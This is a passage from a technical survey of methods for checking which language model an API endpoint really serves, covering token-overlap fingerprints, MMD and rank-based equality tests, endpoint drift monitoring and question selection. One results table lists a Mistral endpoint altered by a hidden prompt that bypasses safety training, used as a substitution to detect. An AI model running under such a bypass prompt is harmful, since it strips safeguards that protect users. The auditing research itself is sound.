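An investigator can still identify a model's relatives from a short list of tokens by looking at which tokens are on it. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave models 250 unfinished texts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded the 20 most likely next tokens for each. Different models divide text into different tokens, so the method converts the tokens to ordinary strings and removes surrounding spaces. It then computes the overlap between two models' lists, which is the number of strings they share divided by the number that occur in either, and averages it over the 250 texts. Two lists of 20 that share 8 strings have an overlap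 of 8/32, or 0.25.

Some of this overlap means little, because words such as "the" are likely after almost any text. To estimate how much overlap to discount, Wu and colleagues compare one model's list for one text with the other model's list for a different text. They do this for 200 random mismatched pairs and subtract their average overlap from the original score. If mismatched lists shared 2 strings, their overlap would be 2/38, or 0.05, and the corrected score would be 0.20.

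The correction matters because the background overlap averaged about 0.13 between Qwen2.5 models but only 0.03 between Llama models, so uncorrected scores make the Qwen models look more closely related than they are. The correction can't account for words that two vocabularies split differently. If one model begins "Ouagadougou" with "Ou" and another with "Oua", their agreement on the answer doesn't raise the score.

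The main test used 32 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. These scores come from a layer just before the output:

| Relationship | Pairs | Raw overlap | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Different sizes within one lineage | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
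| Unrelated, as far as is known | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The highest scores belong to Pythia models of different sizes, which were trained on the same data but share no weights, so a high score doesn't prove that one model descends from another. GPT-2 XL and Meta's OPT 6.7B, trained separately on overlapping web text, had a raw overlap of 0.40, about the same as the overlap between a fine-tuned model and its base.

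The AUC for distinguishing pairs of the same lineage from other pairs was 0.86 at that layer and 0.90 at the output, which is the part an API can reveal. With only the top five tokens, it was still 0.87. Unlike the subspace test, this method therefore works almost as well with short token lists.

Knowing which tokens are likely was also more useful than knowing how likely they are. On 26 of the models, the overlap of the token lists had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for the overlap of the full probability distributions. This may be because the overlap of the distributions depends mostly on one or two very likely tokens, which many models share, while the overlap of the lists gives all 20 tokens equal weight.

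Fine-tuning usually leaves a model close to its relatives, but an investigator could easily mistake one of those relatives for its parent. The researchers tested five models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on outputs from its R1 model. The true base ranked first among 33 candidates in one case and second in the other four, behind another relative. When the researchers removed the base from the list, another relative ranked first in all five cases: the base's instruct version in two, another of DeepSeek's R1-trained models in two, and a newer Qwen model in one.

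An 8-bit quantized copy of one 32B model had an overlap of 0.92 with the original, and 4-bit copies of two models scored 0.85 and 0.82. The most similar pair of different models, Qwen2.5 32B and its instruct version, scored 0.81, so a low score could mean either heavy quantization or fine-tuning.

### Sampling and numerical noise

The server calculates the logits for a token before drawing it, so the draw can't affect them. The first token of a reply is the simplest to compare, because later logits also depend on the tokens already drawn. Once two replies differ, they are continuing different texts, so an investigator has to stop comparing log-probabilities at the first difference.

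The same rounding that makes replies vary at temperature zero also adds noise to the logits. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Beyond Reproducibility*, using four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of chip. They ran each test question 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions, and compared the probabilities only where the preceding text was identical.

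For about 90% of the tokens in the models' top tens, the gap between the highest and lowest probability was under 0.01%. For about 1% of them, it reached 5%. The large changes affected tokens with probabilities between roughly 10% and 90%. The noise in the logits themselves was similar for all tokens, and the softmax function explains the difference. For a small change in a token's logit, its probability changes at the rate

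$$\frac{dp}{d\ell} = p(1-p)$$

which is largest at $p$ = 0.5. If a token's logit rises by 0.1 and the others stay the same, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, while a probability of 99% becomes only 99.1%.

A token's log-probability changes at a rate of $1-p$ with respect to its logit, so raising the logit of a very unlikely token by 0.1 raises its log-probability by almost 0.1. An auditor who compares log-probabilities directly should therefore expect the most noise from unlikely tokens, even though their probabilities hardly change.

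The four models and four chips gave similar results, but the noise grew as the server processed more requests together. Fu and colleagues ran each model on a single chip, so the noise may differ in commercial services that spread a large model over many chips. An auditor can measure the noise by repeating the same request to the trusted deployment, and should treat a difference as suspicious only if it is larger than this noise.

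The subspace and ellipse tests should be less sensitive to this noise. Rounding in the earlier layers changes the hidden vector, but the model still normalises it and multiplies it by the same $W$, so the output stays on the same ellipse. Only rounding in the final steps can move it off the ellipse. The noise did make complete lists harder to collect. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API gave slightly different log-probabilities for identical requests, so they had to work out which values belonged together. They estimated that this could raise the number of requests needed for one list from 25,000 to 133,000.

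When an API returns only text, an investigator has to estimate the probabilities by counting repeated answers, and this brings the sampling error back. If a token has probability $p$ and the investigator takes $n$ samples, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Counting how often a token appears in repeated samples gives an estimate of its probability. For a probability of 50%, the standard error of this estimate is 5 percentage points with 100 samples and still 0.5 points with 10,000. Unlikely tokens may not appear at all. A token with a probability of 2% has a 62% chance of being absent from 24 samples, so counting is a poor way to list the 20 most likely tokens.

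DeepSeek-V3's API didn't return log-probabilities, so Wu and colleagues sampled the model's first token 24 times for each text. They measured only how often the most common token matched the top first token of each of 13 other models. Llama 3.1 8B matched 69% of the time, and the version of it that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs matched 79% of the time. But Qwen3 14B, which wasn't one of DeepSeek's R1-trained models, matched 86% of the time, more than any of the R1-trained models.

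An investigator who can run the reference model can also calculate how probable the endpoint's sampled replies are under that model. The rank-based uniformity test takes this approach and needs only text from the endpoint.

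## Statistical tests on repeated samples

A model seldom gives the same reply twice, but large samples of its replies to the same question have similar distributions. An auditor can therefore still use free-text questions by asking each one many times. They can then use a statistical test to check whether the endpoint's replies differ from those of a trusted reference by more than chance would explain.

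### Maximum mean discrepancy

Most of these tests use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how alike replies are within each collection with how alike they are across the two. If $p$ and $p'$ are two replies from the reference $P$, $q$ and $q'$ are two replies from the endpoint $Q$, and the kernel $k$ is a score for how similar two replies are, then

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

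Some papers call this quantity the squared MMD. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is 0.

Suppose the reference answers "blue" 80% of the time and "green" 20%, while the endpoint gives each answer half the time. Let the kernel be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Two reference answers agree 68% of the time, two endpoint answers agree 50% of the time, and a reference answer agrees with an endpoint answer 50% of the time. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

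The MMD between two samples is rarely exactly 0, even when the models are identical, so the auditor needs to know how large it can get by chance. In a permutation test, the auditor pools the replies to each question, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups and computes the MMD again, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the original. An auditor who rejects every endpoint with a p-value below 0.05 will wrongly reject about 5% of the endpoints that serve an identical model.

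### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this approach to language model APIs. Their null hypothesis is that the endpoint and the reference have the same distribution of replies $y$ to every prompt $x$ in the test:

$$H_0:\; P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

A kernel that recognises only identical replies is of little use here, because long replies almost never repeat. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two replies have the same token:

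$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y'_i]$$

The kernel compares two replies position by position, up to the maximum reply length $L$. For example, "the sky is blue" and "the sky looks blue" match at three of four positions. Because the kernel treats each position separately, it can miss differences in how words are combined. If one model answers "hot tea" or "iced coffee" equally often, and another answers "hot coffee" or "iced tea" equally often, their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is 0 even though they never give the same answer.

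In one study, models continued 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, for up to 50 tokens each at temperature 1. The test compared 250 replies from each of two models, an average of 10 per prompt. Its median power, the probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models.

The median hides large differences between models. The last column shows how often the test rejected an unchanged model:

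| Reference | Watermarked | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test rejected the 8-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B no more often than the original, so a customer could not tell from a pass which of the two they were getting. Detection depended heavily on the kernel. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected each of the three altered versions at most 5% of the time when the kernel counted only identical replies as similar.

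These figures come from comparing tokens. APIs often return only plain text, so an auditor has to compare characters, which makes the test weaker. For Llama 3 8B, the test's power fell from 93% to 38% against the 4-bit copy and from 79% to 30% against the 8-bit copy. Collecting 50 replies per prompt raised the power to 100% and 96%, respectively.

Even when comparing characters, the test always detected a switch to an unrelated model. It was less reliable within the Llama family, detecting a switch from Llama 3.1 70B to the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B only 53% of the time. A dishonest reseller would save money by making this kind of switch.

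### The audit of 31 Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, which served four Llama models. Honest providers may run a model at full or 16-bit precision, so a test rejected an endpoint only if it differed from both. The researchers used a stricter significance level of 1%, repeated each test on ten samples, and failed an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected it. Each set of prompts cost less than $1 per endpoint.

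Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together.

Failing the equality test does not show what the provider changed or whether the change did harm. On a set of programming problems, the full-precision Llama 3.1 8B solved 67% and the 16-bit version 39%. Perplexity's endpoint solved only 6%, but Fireworks's solved 68% and still failed the test. Perplexity's replies also seemed less varied than the reference's. A lower temperature can have that effect, and in a separate experiment with unchanged weights, the test detected a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 every time.

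Passing the test is also limited evidence. Under the audit's rules, the test never rejected an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, and it rejected an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B only 12% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used the test alongside LLMmap to check three unofficial resellers. They warn that a pass applies only to the samples tested and is not proof that the reseller is honest.

### The rank-based uniformity test

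A provider may notice when someone sends the same prompt ten times, and could forward those requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by sending each prompt only once. They take 100 ordinary user requests from a public collection, get one reply to each from the endpoint, and generate 100 replies to each with their own copy of the claimed model.

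They then score every reply with the reference model. Each token's rank is its place in the reference model's list of possible next tokens, starting with the most likely. A reply's score is the average natural logarithm of its tokens' ranks. A reply whose three tokens have ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3 = 0.46.

The test ranks the endpoint's reply among the 100 reference replies to the same prompt. If 30 of them score lower and none ties with it, its percentile is 0.30. If the endpoint serves the reference model, its reply is equally likely to have any rank, so its percentiles over many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that often chooses tokens that are unlikely under the reference model will have too many high percentiles.

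The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the percentiles are from an even spread. With $r_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th smallest of $n$ percentiles, it is

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

For four perfectly spaced percentiles (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875), the sum is 0 and the statistic is 1/48, or 0.02. For 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the statistic is 0.61.

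*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes this test as "grey-box" because it needs token probabilities. But these come from the reference model, so the endpoint only needs to return text. This requirement still limits the test mainly to open-weight models, which auditors can run themselves.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with MMD for the case where a provider uses a substitute model for only some requests. They measured each test's power as the substitute's share rose from 0 to 100%, and took the area under the resulting curve. An area near 1 means the test detects even rare substitution.

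| What the provider serves | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| The same three models, 8-bit | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |
| Mistral 7B with a hidden prompt to bypass safety training | about 0.89 | 0.77–0.80 |

Both tests used 100 replies from the endpoint, but the rank-based test also used the reference's token probabilities and 10,000 of its replies. This extra information may explain some of the rank-based test's advantage. MMD also used only 10 prompts, and Gao and colleagues found that its power increases with the number of prompts. Neither test reliably detected the 8-bit copies.

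The rank-based test is less sensitive to trivial formatting than MMD. MMD rejected Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral 7B in every trial because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each reply. The missing space shifted every character by one position, so that few matched. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD rejected the endpoint in only 21% of trials, close to the 19% for the rank-based test.

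### Choosing among many models with DistDNA

An equality test checks one claimed model. DistDNA, the method that Hu and colleagues built after measuring the effects of temperature, uses MMD to choose among many. It converts each reply into an embedding and computes the MMD for each prompt separately, with a kernel that decreases as the embeddings $a$ and $b$ move apart:

$$k(a,b) = e^{-\|a-b\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

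The constant $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. DistDNA averages the results over the prompts and picks the model with the closest stored reference.

Random sampling makes two models look further apart than they are. If $d^2$ is the true squared distance, $V_q$ and $V_r$ measure how much the endpoint's and the reference's replies vary, and $R_q$ and $R_r$ are the numbers of replies per prompt, the average estimate is

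$$\mathbb{E}[\hat d^2] = d^2 + \frac{V_q}{R_q} + \frac{V_r}{R_r}$$

Suppose both variances are 0.40 and the true squared distance is 0.10. With one reply per prompt on each side, the average estimate is 0.90, of which 0.80 is noise. With four replies it is 0.30, and with 16 it is 0.15. The noise is proportional to 1/R, where R is the number of replies per prompt on each side.

The last term also puts models with varied replies at a disadvantage, since they seem further from every endpoint, including their own. Hu and colleagues found that subtracting the estimated noise improved accuracy in some tests and reduced it in others.

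The main experiment used 115 checkpoints, each with eight references collected at random temperatures and top-p values between 0.7 and 1. The unknown model gave four replies to each of 20 prompts. The researchers repeated this at 36 combinations of temperature and top-p, both from 0.1 to 1, so many of the settings were outside the range used for the references.

| Method | Nearest reference | Trained classifier |
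|---|---|---|
| LLM DNA | 73.7% | 84.2% |
| DistDNA, average embeddings only | 80.4% | 89.4% |
| DistDNA, full distributions | 81.3% | 89.9% |

Random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time. DistDNA's improvement over LLM DNA, listed as 10.36% in the paper's abstract, is a relative gain equal to 7.6 percentage points. Most of the gain remains when DistDNA compares only the average embedding for each prompt, so variation among replies to the same prompt adds little.

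Asking fewer questions more often was a better use of a fixed budget. In a smaller experiment with 30 checkpoints and a trained classifier, Hu and colleagues divided 80 replies in different ways:

| Prompts × replies to each | DistDNA | LLM DNA |
|---|---|---|
| 80 × 1 | 92.4% | 64.5% |
| 40 × 2 | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| 20 × 4 | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| 10 × 8 | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| 5 × 16 | 99.8% | 99.5% |

LLM DNA performs almost as well as the other method when each prompt has 16 replies, so repeating prompts matters more here than the choice between the two methods. Five prompts may be too few for a longer list with many closely related models, since some pairs could answer all five similarly. The references also take a lot of sampling, at 640 replies per checkpoint.

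DistDNA often fails to reject models that are missing from its list. When Hu and colleagues set a distance threshold meant to accept 95% of known models, it also accepted 83.5% of unknown ones. A trained filter reduced this to 52.2%. A reseller's customer could therefore easily get a confident but wrong identification if the true model isn't among the candidates.

### Why honest endpoints fail

The main objection to equality tests is that they detect any difference in the replies, whatever its cause. An honest provider that serves the right weights but adds its own system prompt may therefore fail the test.

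Wang and colleagues measured this with five small open models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. They kept the weights and sampling settings fixed and added one of three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant.", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. They then tested each model's replies against its replies without a system prompt. The table shows how many of the five models each test rejected. AgentProv is the researchers' own test, and they adapted LLMmap to compare two sets of replies.

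| Test | Space | Short prompt | Long prompt | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Rank-based test | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Adapted LLMmap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| AgentProv | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 15 (7%) |

The exact percentages are uncertain because the 15 comparisons reuse the same five models, and larger models might give different results. But a test that can reject a model because of one added space cannot by itself justify accusing a provider of fraud.

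Whether these rejections are errors depends on what the auditor wants to know. Zhu and colleagues counted it as a success when their test detected a hidden prompt that bypassed safety training, even though the weights were genuine. The replies have changed in these cases, but that doesn't prove the provider changed the model.

### Traces of the serving software

Changes to the software and hardware that run a model can also cause an honest endpoint to fail. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a system that compares an endpoint with its own past. Each check sends 800 short requests, converts the replies into embeddings, and compares them with an earlier set using the energy distance:

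$$E(X,Y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

$X$ and $X'$ are embeddings of two replies from the earlier set, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are embeddings of two replies from the new set. The formula resembles MMD but uses distances instead of similarities, so the signs are reversed.

An auditor who ran an independent test every hour at the 5% level would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a day. To avoid this, Leshin and colleagues combine the evidence from successive checks using e-values. If nothing has changed, an e-value averages at most 1, so it reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time. Auditors can combine suitable e-values over time and keep this 5% limit however often they check.

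In controlled tests, the system detected a new model family, a new version, an 8-bit copy and a change of serving software at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Detecting the software change is a problem for an auditor, because the model was still the same.

The researchers also monitored providers of Moonshot's Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint found a change, while Moonshot's own endpoint showed none. In December, the system reported a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

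These differences can be regular enough to identify the software and hardware running a model. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) tried to identify three parts of a system from its text replies alone: the inference engine (the program that runs the model), the attention backend (the code that calculates how tokens relate to each other) and the type of graphics chip. They tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 30 combinations of these parts.

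Rounding differences between systems become visible when two answers are almost equally likely. When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, Qwen2.5 7B gave "yes" a probability of 38%, 50% or 56%, depending on the system. Besides yes-or-no questions, the tests included recalling a rare string of characters, finding a number in a long text, and repeating a sentence 100 times. Each task strains a different stage of the computation.

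| Temperature | Engine | Attention backend | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 71% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 76% | 58% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 76% | 46% | 58% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 17% | 33% |

The classifier's perfect scores at temperature zero come from favourable conditions. The researchers knew the model and its system prompt and controlled how the server grouped requests, so the classifier only had to recognise patterns it had already seen. With a group size absent from the training data, accuracy ranged from 68% to 99%. When the classifier had trained on samples from a different nonzero temperature, its accuracy at identifying the engine fell to between 38% and 49%.

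A customer could use this method to check whether a provider runs the hardware it advertises.

### Making the tests less sensitive

An auditor can count more configurations of a model as legitimate. Gao and colleagues accepted both full and 16-bit precision, and an auditor could add references with common system prompts or different serving software. Each addition makes an endpoint that serves the claimed model less likely to fail the test, but also makes substitutes harder to detect.

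Wang and colleagues instead compare choices that a system prompt is less likely to affect. They give a model a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools (outside programs the model can call) that could do it. The tools have equivalent descriptions and are listed in random order, so the choice mainly reflects the model's preference. The researchers ask for 50 choices in each of 20 situations and compare how often each model picks each tool, using an MMD that counts only identical choices as similar.

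This test rejected all 630 pairs of different checkpoints and none of 36 checkpoints compared with themselves. It falsely rejected two of six models when a system prompt told them how to use tools. It also rejected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B but wrongly accepted a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B, which both text-based tests rejected.

Of nine endpoints offered through OpenRouter, AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test accepted two, and Model Equality Testing accepted one. Nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right. Five of the endpoints showed signs of hidden system prompts, which could explain some of the disagreement between the tests.

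## What makes a question useful for telling models apart

A question helps identify a model only if that model tends to repeat its answer and other models tend to answer differently. Pasquini and colleagues treated these as separate conditions when they chose LLMmap's questions, and *AdaptPrint* looks for a similar balance in free text. When the answers are countable, information theory combines the two conditions into one number.

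### Stability and difference in one number

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. If $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

Let $M$ be the unknown model and $A$ its answer. $H(A)$ is the entropy when the investigator doesn't know which model replied, so it covers the mixed answers of all the candidates. The conditional entropy $H(A \mid M)$ is the average entropy within each model. The difference between them is the mutual information, which is how much the answer reveals about the model on average:

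$$I(M;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid M)$$

A good question therefore produces a lot of variation overall and little within each model. Here are three cases with two equally likely models:

| How the models answer | H(A) | H(A\|M) | I(M;A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always answer "blue" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both choose evenly among the same 100 words | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0 |
| One answers "blue" 90% of the time and "green" 10%; the other does the reverse | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

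In the first case, each model always gives the same answer, but so do all the others. In the second, the answers vary widely, but none of the variation depends on which model is answering. In the third, each word makes up half of the mixed answers, so $H(A)$ is 1 bit, while each model's own answers have an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

Mutual information also equals the average fall in the investigator's uncertainty about the model. If two models are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the answer "blue" raises the probability of one model to 90%, the uncertainty falls by 0.53 bits, to 0.47. Asking the same question again raises the total information to 0.74 bits rather than doubling it to 1.06, because the second answer often only confirms the first.

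Identifying one of 94 equally likely models takes log₂ 94, or about 6.6, bits of information. A question with two possible answers supplies at most 1 bit, so it takes at least seven such questions. If each supplies 0.53 bits, it takes at least thirteen, and more if their answers give overlapping information.

For two equally likely models, mutual information is also called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Bruckner used it to measure the distance between models' one-word answers. The median for a single question was 0.489 bits between two different models, close to the third case above. It was 0.075 bits between two halves of one model's answers, where the true value is 0. The 0.075 is error from having few samples, and the 0.489 probably includes some of the same error.

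### How often models agree

Short questions often get stable answers, but many models give the same ones. In 28 of the 96 categories in Parikh's census of 105 models, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. "Sahara" made up 99% of the replies for deserts, "oak" 95% for trees and "rose" 92% for flowers. Even when the request was only "Pick a word", 46% of replies were "serendipity". The most varied category was virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up 23% of replies.

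This agreement limits how much an investigator can learn from a question, because mutual information can't exceed $H(A)$. The census collected about 840 answers per category, so about 42 of the tree answers weren't oak. Even if those 42 all named different trees, $H(A)$ would be only 0.56 bits. An investigator would need at least twelve questions like this to identify one of 94 models, and probably many more.

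Models that avoid the most common answer often agree on the second choice. "Mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and "Tesla" 95% of the inventors other than Edison. Of the 105 models, 27 never gave an answer that was unique to them. An investigator can identify such a model only from its combination of answers. Related models also share some of their rare answers. Of the 93 models with at least one relative in the census, 56 had a relative as their nearest neighbour, compared with about 43 expected from the models' general tendency to avoid common answers.

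Parikh measured how unusual each answer was by its surprisal:

$$s(a) = -\log_2\frac{n(a)+1}{N+V}$$

Here $n(a)$ is how many times other models gave the answer, $N$ is their total number of answers, and $V$ is the number of different answers. If 790 of 832 answers from other models are "oak" and there are ten different answers, "oak" scores 0.09 bits and a tree that no other model named scores about 9.7 bits. The models' average scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4.

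A high average can come from stable habits or from random variation, so it doesn't by itself make a model easy to identify. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 1.76 bits, but it answered "gouda" when asked for a cheese and "mango" when asked for a fruit all eight times. DeepSeek v3.2 averaged 3.23 bits, largely because its answers varied. Fable's habits are easier to use because a few samples are enough to find them and a few more are enough to check them.

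Training seems to make models more repeatable and more alike. Parikh tested successive checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the average entropy of its answers from 3.19 to 1.35 bits, but also raised the share that matched the most common answer in the census from 23% to 54%. Later training stages had little further effect. Part of fine-tuning's effect may come from the model learning to answer questions at all, because Parikh had to sample the base version by having it continue plain text.

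The wording of a question can matter as much as its subject. The answers to "Name a gemstone" were mostly diamond (30%), sapphire (27%), ruby (21%) and emerald (14%), but when Parikh asked 44 models for "a precious stone", 88% of the answers were diamond. An investigator who rewords a question therefore needs new reference answers, and may lose most of the information that distinguishes the models. Asking for something unusual helps only somewhat. The same 44 models named 4 different fruits when asked for a fruit and 12 when asked for an unusual one, but 78% of the answers to the second question were durian or rambutan.

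Reasoning before answering also made models' answers more conventional. Across 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, average surprisal was 1.54 bits at the default setting and 2.10 bits with reasoning off. Turning it off may therefore make some questions more useful, as long as the reference answers were also collected with reasoning off.

### What a prescribed format does

A structured probe needs countable answers, but it doesn't need a data format such as JSON, and requesting one can make the question less useful. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) repeated 31 of the census questions in July 2026, asking the same questions in two formats. One told the model to reply with a single word, and the other told it to reply in a form such as {"word": "oak"}. Each model gave four answers in each format.

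With JSON, average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. For "Pick a word", the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The effect depended on the format:

| Requested format | Change in average surprisal | Share of "serendipity" |
|---|---|---|
| One word | – | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 bits | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 bits | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 bits | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 bits | 52% |
| Word in square brackets | +0.13 bits | 41% |

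The changes for YAML and CSV were not statistically significant. Parikh thinks JSON and XML have a larger effect because developers train models to use them when calling tools, though this experiment couldn't establish the cause.

Each model's answers varied almost as much in JSON as in plain words. With four tries per question, the ratio of different answers to tries was 0.39 for JSON and 0.42 for plain words. JSON thus made models more alike without making each one much more repeatable, which suggests that it lowers mutual information on average. Parikh did not test identification, so the loss in accuracy is unknown.

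For some pairs of models, however, asking for JSON makes a question more useful. Asked to name a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 each answered "mango" in all 20 plain replies, so the plain version can't tell them apart. In JSON, Terra answered "apple" all 20 times and Fable answered "mango" 19 times. If these rates are accurate, one JSON reply gives at least 0.85 bits of information about which of the two models wrote it.

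Asking for JSON can also create habits in a model's answers. When asked for a colour, Fable never answered "cerulean" in plain replies but always did in JSON. Parikh repeated 144 cases in which a model had seemed to have a stable, unusual answer. JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 of them, often back to the most common one. An auditor who compared JSON replies with a profile of plain replies could therefore mistake a change of format for a change of model.

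The reference and the endpoint need the same answer format, and a plain word is probably the best default. Asking for JSON can serve as an additional question if the investigator has a separate profile for it. Enforcing JSON through an API setting makes little difference compared with only asking for it. On the 36 models that supported enforcement, average surprisal was 1.56 bits when Parikh asked for JSON and 1.53 when the API enforced it.

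A one-word limit is also a format, so Parikh checked whether it caused the agreement in the census. Without the limit, "oak" still made up 95% of the trees named. But the models' average surprisal scores with and without the limit correlated at only 0.58, so even this mild instruction affects which models look unusual.

### Choosing the questions

Parikh had 66 questions that all 94 models in his identification study had answered eight times. These questions can form about 211 billion different sets of ten, too many to test. He therefore followed LLMmap in using a greedy search, which takes only 615 comparisons to choose ten questions.

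At each step, the search adds the question that most raises the average logarithm of the probability assigned to the true model. If the probabilities are accurate, this average equals $-H(M \mid A)$, the negative of the uncertainty about the model $M$ that remains after seeing the answers $A$. Raising it is then the same as raising the mutual information between $M$ and $A$.

*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) proves that if each model's answers to different questions are independent of one another, greedy search finds a set of questions with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question adds no more information to a large set than to a smaller set within it.

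A hidden system prompt breaks the independence assumption because it influences all the answers. A question that reveals little about the model can still help by revealing something about the prompt. This may partly explain Pasquini and colleagues' finding that random strings of characters, which identify models poorly by themselves, can improve a varied set of questions.

The guarantee also assumes that the investigator knows the true probabilities, while Parikh had to estimate them from a few answers. To avoid rewarding questions that did well by luck, he chose the questions using half of each model's answers and tested them on the other half. He then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The table shows how often each set identified the exact model, with two answers to each question:

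| Questions | Random set | Selected set | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.8% | 62.0% | 23.2 points |
| 10 | 67.5% | 81.1% | 13.6 points |
| 15 | 80.6% | 90.7% | 10.1 points |
| 20 | 87.9% | 95.8% | 7.9 points |
| 25 | 92.7% | 97.1% | 4.4 points |

Question selection matters most when the investigator can ask only a few. Parikh also expects the gain to be smaller for models outside the 94, since the search selected questions that separate those 94.

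The two halves of the data produced quite different lists, with only bird, dessert, landmark and reptile in the first ten of both. One list began with mammal and the other with building, yet after five questions their accuracy was 61% and 63%. Many questions evidently provide similar information, so an investigator shouldn't put much weight on any one of them.

An investigator can also choose each question based on the answers so far. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) describes such a method for finding the best model for a task, which favours queries on which the leading candidates give different replies. The same idea should help with identification. If the first ten answers leave only two plausible models, the investigator can stop asking questions on which those two agree.

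Verification needs a different kind of question. Suppose one of 94 models always answers "gouda" and the other 93 always answer "cheddar". This question provides only 0.085 bits on average for identifying an unknown model, because the answer will almost always be "cheddar". But it is ideal for checking an endpoint that is supposed to serve the "gouda" model, since any other answer shows that it doesn't.

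A question is generally useful for verification if the claimed model answers it consistently and other models rarely give the same answer. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) selects multiple-choice questions this way. In one example, a relative of the source model matched the source's answers on 39 of 40 selected questions, and an unrelated model matched on 10. On 40 random questions, the relative matched on 32 and the unrelated model on 21.

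### Why countable answers are easier to use

A long reply contains at least as much information about its source as its first word alone, because it includes that word. Sun and colleagues' classifier did far better with longer texts than with the first token alone. But the probabilities of countable answers are much easier to estimate.

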